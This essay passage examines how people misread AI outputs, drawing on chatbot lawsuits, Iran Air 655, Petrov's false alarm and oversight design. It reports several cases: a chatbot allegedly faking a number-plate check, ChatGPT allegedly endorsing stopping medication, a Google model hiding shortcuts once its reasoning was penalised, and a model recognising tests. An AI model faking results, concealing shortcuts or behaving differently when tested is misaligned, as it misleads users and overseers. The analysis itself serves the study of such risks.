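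The ruling is weaker than it sounds, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume the allegations are true. The passage about meaning also concerned only whether Google could be liable as a component supplier. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this may give claimants false hope. The case never reached trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the suit.

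The suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 a judge approved coordinating at least nine of them, including Allan Brooks's, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, the court found that the cases shared questions of law and fact. That finding affects where and how the cases proceed but doesn't settle who caused the harm.

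Causation can involve more than one disputed link, as in a suit filed in October 2026. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February after stopping her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal and told her she had "absolutely no need to worry". If so, the output endorsed stopping, and she did not misread it. But her parents must show both that ChatGPT led her to stop the medication and that stopping it killed her. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that the medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

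Her parents' lawyers also argue that OpenAI could have designed the product differently. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give its guidance on medical advice less authority. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and pointed out that Wan had used a model it has since withdrawn. It had not yet answered in court when the suit was reported.

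A court can also act before anyone has proved causation. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for several weeks after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and meant to prevent future harm, so the judge did not have to decide what ChatGPT had caused.

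No court appears to have ruled on causation in the Gavalas case. One allegation in The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* would matter to Hart and Honoré's test. Gavalas sent Gemini a photograph of a car's number plate, and Gemini allegedly pretended to run a check and replied, "It is them." If so, he based later decisions on invented evidence, and Google would struggle to describe those decisions as informed.

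State governments may be able to avoid tracing individual harms to an AI's answers. Florida, for example, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A state that claims a company misled the public about its product's safety can generally win without proving that a particular answer caused a particular death, but it will probably have to prove causation if it also seeks compensation for individual injuries.

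### Blaming the nearest person

Blaming whichever human was closest when a system failed is the opposite mistake to blaming the AI for everything. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Suppose that after the poisonings, the camp's owners install an AI monitor that tests the pond and shows a green or red light. Nora has to press a button to confirm each result. One morning the light is wrongly green. She has sixty thirsty children waiting and no test kit of her own, so she presses the button. The owners later cite her confirmation as proof that the mistake was hers.

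*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement "trivial monitoring", because the human can only let the system continue or stop it. It warns that such review can protect a faulty system, which stays in use while the reviewer takes the blame. It also cites four conditions for effective oversight: the person needs an adequate understanding of the system, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene and the right intentions. With the monitor, Nora means well and can press a button, but she has no way of knowing when the light is wrong. On the night she asked the chatbot, she had more freedom and could have phoned somebody, so it is fairer to blame her for that decision.

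More human involvement does not make responsibility clearer. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: trivial monitoring, a single human decision at the end, and a back-and-forth between human and machine, such as a person working with a language model. They argue that each exchange in the last arrangement reveals more about how the result came about but makes it harder to assign responsibility for it. Brooks's log shows every step of his three weeks with ChatGPT, but responsibility is still hard to assign because his questions and its answers shaped each other.

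The word "misreading" can itself put the user in the crumple zone, because it suggests that the user was at fault. One way to check whether that is true is to count how many other people make the same mistake. If one person in a thousand takes the answer about boiling as clearance to drink from the pond, the cause is probably something about that person. If three in ten do, most people still understand the answer correctly, but a developer that knows the figure has little excuse for leaving the wording unchanged.

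## How one misreading could become a catastrophe

Nora's mistake made twenty children ill. It couldn't have hurt many more people, because she was in charge of only one camp's drinking water. Someone who made a similar mistake while in charge of a city's water or a warship could kill hundreds.

For a misreading to become a catastrophe, three conditions must hold.

1. The person has the means to do great harm.
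2. The act is hard to reverse.
3. No independent check stands between the belief and the act.

A check is independent if the mistake that produced the belief would not also make the check confirm the belief. A second doctor who examines the patient provides an independent check on the first doctor's diagnosis, but one who only reads the first doctor's notes does not.

None of the chatbot cases described so far clearly meets all three conditions. The man in the bromide case could poison only himself, and Allan Brooks's warnings to the authorities led to no disaster. The closest real example is a military one from 1988.

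### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's advanced air-defence system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their position, speed and height. It could not tell what type of aircraft they were, so the crew had to judge that.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and its destruction. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane left Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighter jets. An operator's equipment briefly picked up an identification code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced that the approaching aircraft was an F-14.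 The code may well have come from a military plane on the ground, because the equipment was still set to the airfield area. If so, the crew had already misread an output by attributing the code of a plane on the ground to the one in the air.

As the airliner came closer, the ship's tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending, as an attacking plane might. But the ship's recordings show that it climbed continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, and the coordinator's own display would have shown the same. The captain's adviser on air defence also had the correct height on his console, but he passed on the report without looking. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people who had made it. Captain William Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

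General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, blamed the coordinator's error on stress and fatigue. He also cited the Navy's medical experts, who suggested that the error was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) gives a different explanation. Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, writes that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. The reply that 4474 was descending was therefore true, but it described the wrong plane. On this account Rogers made the same mistake as the man who asked about charcoal smoke, though his was more excusable because the number had changed without his knowledge. Both explanations could be right,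 since the coordinator's reports would have seemed to confirm the reply.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and was low enough to attack whether or not it was climbing. Crowe's view deserves some caution because he was defending the Navy's conduct. According to Cox, Crowe had also told the press that the Vincennes was in international waters, and later admitted this was wrong. But the captain did have several other reasons to fire, so we can't be sure a correct report would have saved the plane.

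The third condition held even though plenty of people could have checked. Three other members of the crew agreed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Cox describes a better check on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing steadily, noticed that it gave off no signals typical of an F-14, and judged that it was an airliner. He said nothing because he assumed that the Vincennes crew, with their superior radar, had a clearer picture.

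### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when alarms reported an American nuclear attack. The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth recounts in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that Petrov correctly judged the alarms to be false. Petrov later explained that the system had reported only five missiles, far too few for a real first strike.

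Neither case involved modern AI. The Soviet system raised alarms and Aegis displayed measurements, but neither could explain its output in fluent prose or agree with its operator. Petrov's alarm also clearly reported an attack, so if he had believed it and war had followed, the error would have been a false output rather than a misreading.

Petrov was right to distrust his machine, but the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe theirs, at least about the plane's height, so people in such jobs should not simply trust machines less. Comparing the alarm with his own knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start helped Petrov, because the faulty system could not have influenced that knowledge. The adviser on the Vincennes could also have made a comparison, by glancing at his console.

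### Lone attackers

A lone attacker usually lacks the means to cause a catastrophe. Nobody else needs to approve the plan, and killing is irreversible, but most people could not kill hundreds even if they wanted to. The attackers described earlier who had used chatbots killed eight people at most. Larger attacks generally take materials, skill and time, and each stage of preparation gives other people a chance to notice.

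If a chatbot knowingly supplies the means a person lacks, it is assisting them rather than being misread. A catastrophe in which the chatbot's involvement was purely pseudo-active would therefore have to start with someone who already had the means, such as an airline pilot or a scientist who works with dangerous viruses.

*Manipulating Minds*, a study by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the research organisation RAND, examines the related question of whether chatbots that cause or amplify delusions could threaten national security. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that the researchers found 49 documented cases and consider it hard to turn a belief into a particular action. They expect delusions that develop by accident to stay limited in scale, and not to be concentrated among people whose positions affect national security. They worry more that an adversary, or a severely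 misaligned future AI, could target such people deliberately.

This is fairly reassuring about lone attackers, though 49 cases are a weak basis for any forecast. It's less reassuring about misreadings in general, because healthy people misread things too. For example, nobody has suggested that the adviser on the Vincennes was delusional. Deliberate targeting mostly falls outside pseudo-active involvement, because if an enemy has altered a chatbot to confirm a general's suspicions, a general who reads its output as confirmation hasn't misread it.

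### Military and political leaders

Leaders already have the means to cause a catastrophe, because other people carry out their orders. Suppose a president asks a chatbot whether a neighbouring country's military exercise could be cover for an invasion. It replies, correctly, that armies have used exercises in this way and that the troop movements described are consistent with it. The president makes the same mistake as in the balcony example, reading a statement that an invasion is possible as an assessment that one is coming, and orders a first strike.

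A president who wants to act on a belief normally has to get past ministers, generals and intelligence agencies. These checks are much stronger than anything a lone attacker faces, but they depend on people who are willing to disagree and have time to do it. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft. A dictator may have weeks to decide but hear no objection because nobody around him is willing to disagree.

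How far leaders would defer to an AI is uncertain. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public in nine countries for automation bias in security decisions. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A politician who uses a chatbot every day without knowing much about how it works could belong to the vulnerable middle group. But the participants were not commanders and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the experiment is better evidence about who is prone to automation bias than about how often a government would act on it.

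### Infrastructure and laboratories

Industrial accidents show that trained operators can misread instruments. Hallsworth mentions the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which a valve stuck open but operators believed it had closed because of a control-room indicator light. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. He also mentions the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where workers misinterpreted ambiguous pressure readings before the 2010 explosion that killed 11 people.

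Language models add explanations to what the instruments show. Hallsworth argues that the models' fluent caveats can make them seem like a second supervisor, so the human supervisor relaxes.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this arrangement with a simulated controller that tracked demand on the German electricity grid and adjusted generation. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini each wrote a one-sentence explanation of what the controller did. Falsifying the demand readings by 600 megawatts for ten time steps shifted the controller's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity.

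None of the 30 explanations from those ten steps flagged a problem, and one called the controller's reaction "a routine response" to rising demand. An operator who took this as confirmation that the readings were sound would have misread it, because the model's task was to explain the decision and it had no second source to check the readings against.

Raval and colleagues also gave each model 20 decisions in which the controller had moved generation the wrong way although a better option was available. The models justified the wrong decision in 80% to 95% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers asked why the controller had made its choice, which presupposes a good reason. The falsified readings are better evidence, but the error in them may have been too small for any reasonable alarm to detect. The researchers did not try larger errors or compare the models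 with a simple statistical detector.

Raval and colleagues assume that operators would believe these explanations, but say they did not test this. They suggest that even ten participants trying to pick out the corrupted explanations would be a useful start. The simulation was also far from catastrophic, because the controller could change generation by at most 5 megawatts at a time, which makes no measurable difference on a 50-gigawatt grid. A real danger would require a much more powerful controller, or an operator who made large manual changes because of what the explanation seemed to confirm.

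In a laboratory, misreading an accurate percentage could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a technician asks an AI whether a treatment inactivates a virus, and the AI correctly replies that the treatment inactivates 99.99% of virus particles. The technician takes this to mean that the sample is safe to handle outside the secure area. If the sample held a billion particles, 100,000 are still active. The technician could find this out by trying to grow the virus from the treated sample, a check that is independent of what the AI wrote and how anyone understood it.

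### AI developers

An AI developer can misread a reassuring test result as proof that a model is safe. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that shows how this could happen. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the reasoning the model writes down as it works. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

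A developer who looked only at the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, and could have mistaken silence for approval, as the office worker did. Google avoided this error because it also measured the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention. It cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Test results are also harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence on how much this affects its results is mixed. A developer could therefore see a model behave well in tests and wrongly infer that it will behave well everywhere.

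If the developer releases the model and it later attacks a power grid, the model's part in the attack is active, while the test result's part in the decision to release is pseudo-active, provided that the result, read fairly, did not show the model to be safe. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, as OpenAI began to do within days with its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done.

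### An estimate with invented numbers

Nobody has the data to calculate how often misreadings will cause catastrophes. All the inputs to the estimate below are invented, but it can still show which facts would matter most.

| | People | Chance per person each year | Share that becomes a catastrophe | Catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | 1 billion users | 1 in 10 million acts violently on a misreading | 1 in 100,000 has the means of mass harm | 0.001 |
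| Powerful officials | 1,000 | 1% make a grave misreading | 1% that no one stops it | 0.1 |

In the first row, 100 people a year act violently, causing one catastrophe in a thousand years. In the second, ten officials a year make a grave misreading, causing one catastrophe in ten years. The officials cause catastrophes a hundred times as often, although there are only a millionth as many of them, because they already have the means to cause one.

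The inputs are multiplied together, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. The number of chatbot users is roughly known, and a better count could hardly change the first result by more than a factor of two or three. But the chance that an official gravely misreads an AI in a given year could easily be 0.01% instead of 1%, which would lower the second result to 0.001, the same as the first.

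The historical record is only a weak test of these numbers. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, apparently without a catastrophe of this kind. If the rate had been 0.1 a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 67%. At one a year, the chance would be only about 2%, so the record is evidence against a rate that high so far. The future rate could still be that high, since officials may come to use AI for much more serious decisions.

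The most important input may be the 1% chance that no one stops the official, because it depends on how governments organise their advice. If each of two advisers would miss a grave misreading 10% of the time, and they judge it independently, both will miss it 1% of the time, which is the figure used in the estimate. But if both rely on the same AI model as the official, they may miss the same misreadings, which would raise the chance above 1%.

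| Number of advisers | Catastrophes a year if they fail independently | Catastrophes a year if they always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1 |

Even partial dependence between the advisers lets many more misreadings through. If the second adviser misses half of the misreadings that the first one misses, the two together let 5% through instead of 1%, and the rate rises to 0.5 a year.

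### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could object that four advisers is far too few, because a war or an attack on a power grid also involves planners, lawyers, technicians and the people who carry it out. If even a few of them would independently refuse, a misreading is very unlikely to get past them all. Most grand plans also fail for ordinary reasons such as missing parts or bad weather.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, makes a stronger version of this argument about human extinction. His team looked for ways AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, and concluded that none could happen by accident. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without humans to maintain it.

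Vermeer's conclusion doesn't apply to pseudo-active involvement, because it is about extinction, and a catastrophe can fall far short of that. His team thinks humanity would probably survive the detonation of all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, which would still be the worst disaster in history. His list of requirements also assumes that the AI is trying to do harm. When a person misreads an output, the AI doesn't need a goal, or control over weapons if the person already has it.

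The number of people involved is a better argument, and a good reason to expect that most dangerous misreadings will come to nothing, but only if those people judge the matter separately. Suppose the president's defence minister and intelligence chief each ask the same chatbot about the neighbour's military exercise, and it tells them both that the troop movements are consistent with an invasion. Three people now agree, and the president may feel that two experts have confirmed the danger, but he has no more independent support than the woman with the well had.

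Advisers who use the same model won't always make the same mistake, because they know different things and word their questions differently. But an adviser who wants to know whether the president is right may well ask a leading question, which makes a shared mistake more likely. Advisers who use different companies' models would be somewhat more independent.

Many people can also take part in a decision without slowing it down. The Vincennes had a trained crew and an established procedure, and the commander of the regional task force had agreed the ship could fire if the aircraft ignored its warnings. All of this took seven minutes. Militaries design air defence to be fast because a real attack leaves no time for debate, and this speed removes many of the steps the sceptic relies on.

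### Two-person rules and separate sources

A two-person rule stops anyone from carrying out a dangerous act alone. It is a good defence against one malicious or deluded person, but a weaker defence against misreadings, because the second person often confirms only that the order is genuine. For example, the American officers who would launch nuclear missiles have to verify that the order came from the president, but nobody has to agree that the president has understood the evidence.

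A two-person rule can catch a misreading only if the second person sees the original output and interprets it before hearing the first person's interpretation. On the Vincennes, this would have taken one look at the altitude reading. Crowe recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm or reject important reports, such as a descent, particularly when the captain is close to firing. He also pointed out that nobody can double-check every piece of data during a battle. A workable rule would therefore cover only the few facts that could change the decision, and the people in charge would have to choose them in advance.

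Better displays can make that check quicker. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so the captain could not use them to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Crowe proposed that they show whether an aircraft is ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, which at least avoided making the nearest sailor a moral crumple zone who takes the blame for the system's failures.

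Separate sources are a stronger safeguard than a second reader, because two careful people can both misunderstand the same ambiguous sentence. Raval and colleagues suggest giving the model that explains the grid controller a second demand estimate from a separate source, but they have not tested this. The president could check satellite images or call the neighbouring government rather than read another summary of the same reports. Two AI-written summaries that look independent may come from one model using the same data.

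A separate source of information doesn't help if the person who has it stays silent, as Carlson did out of respect for the other ship's radar. People with less advanced tools may defer to a powerful AI in the same way, even when they have information it lacks. An organisation can reduce this risk by requiring the people responsible for each source to report their conclusions before they learn the others'.

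AI developers can ask outsiders to review their evidence. Two groups reviewed Anthropic's (2025) assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers: an internal team whose job is to challenge such assessments, and METR, an independent evaluator. METR is the better check because its staff do not work for the company that wants to release the model. But this was a pilot, and Anthropic had already decided that its own rules did not require the report for Opus 4, so it is not yet known whether such reviews work when an objection would delay a valuable release. Outside evaluators also need enough access to run their own tests, because a reviewer who can only read the developer's results may misread them in the same way as the developer.
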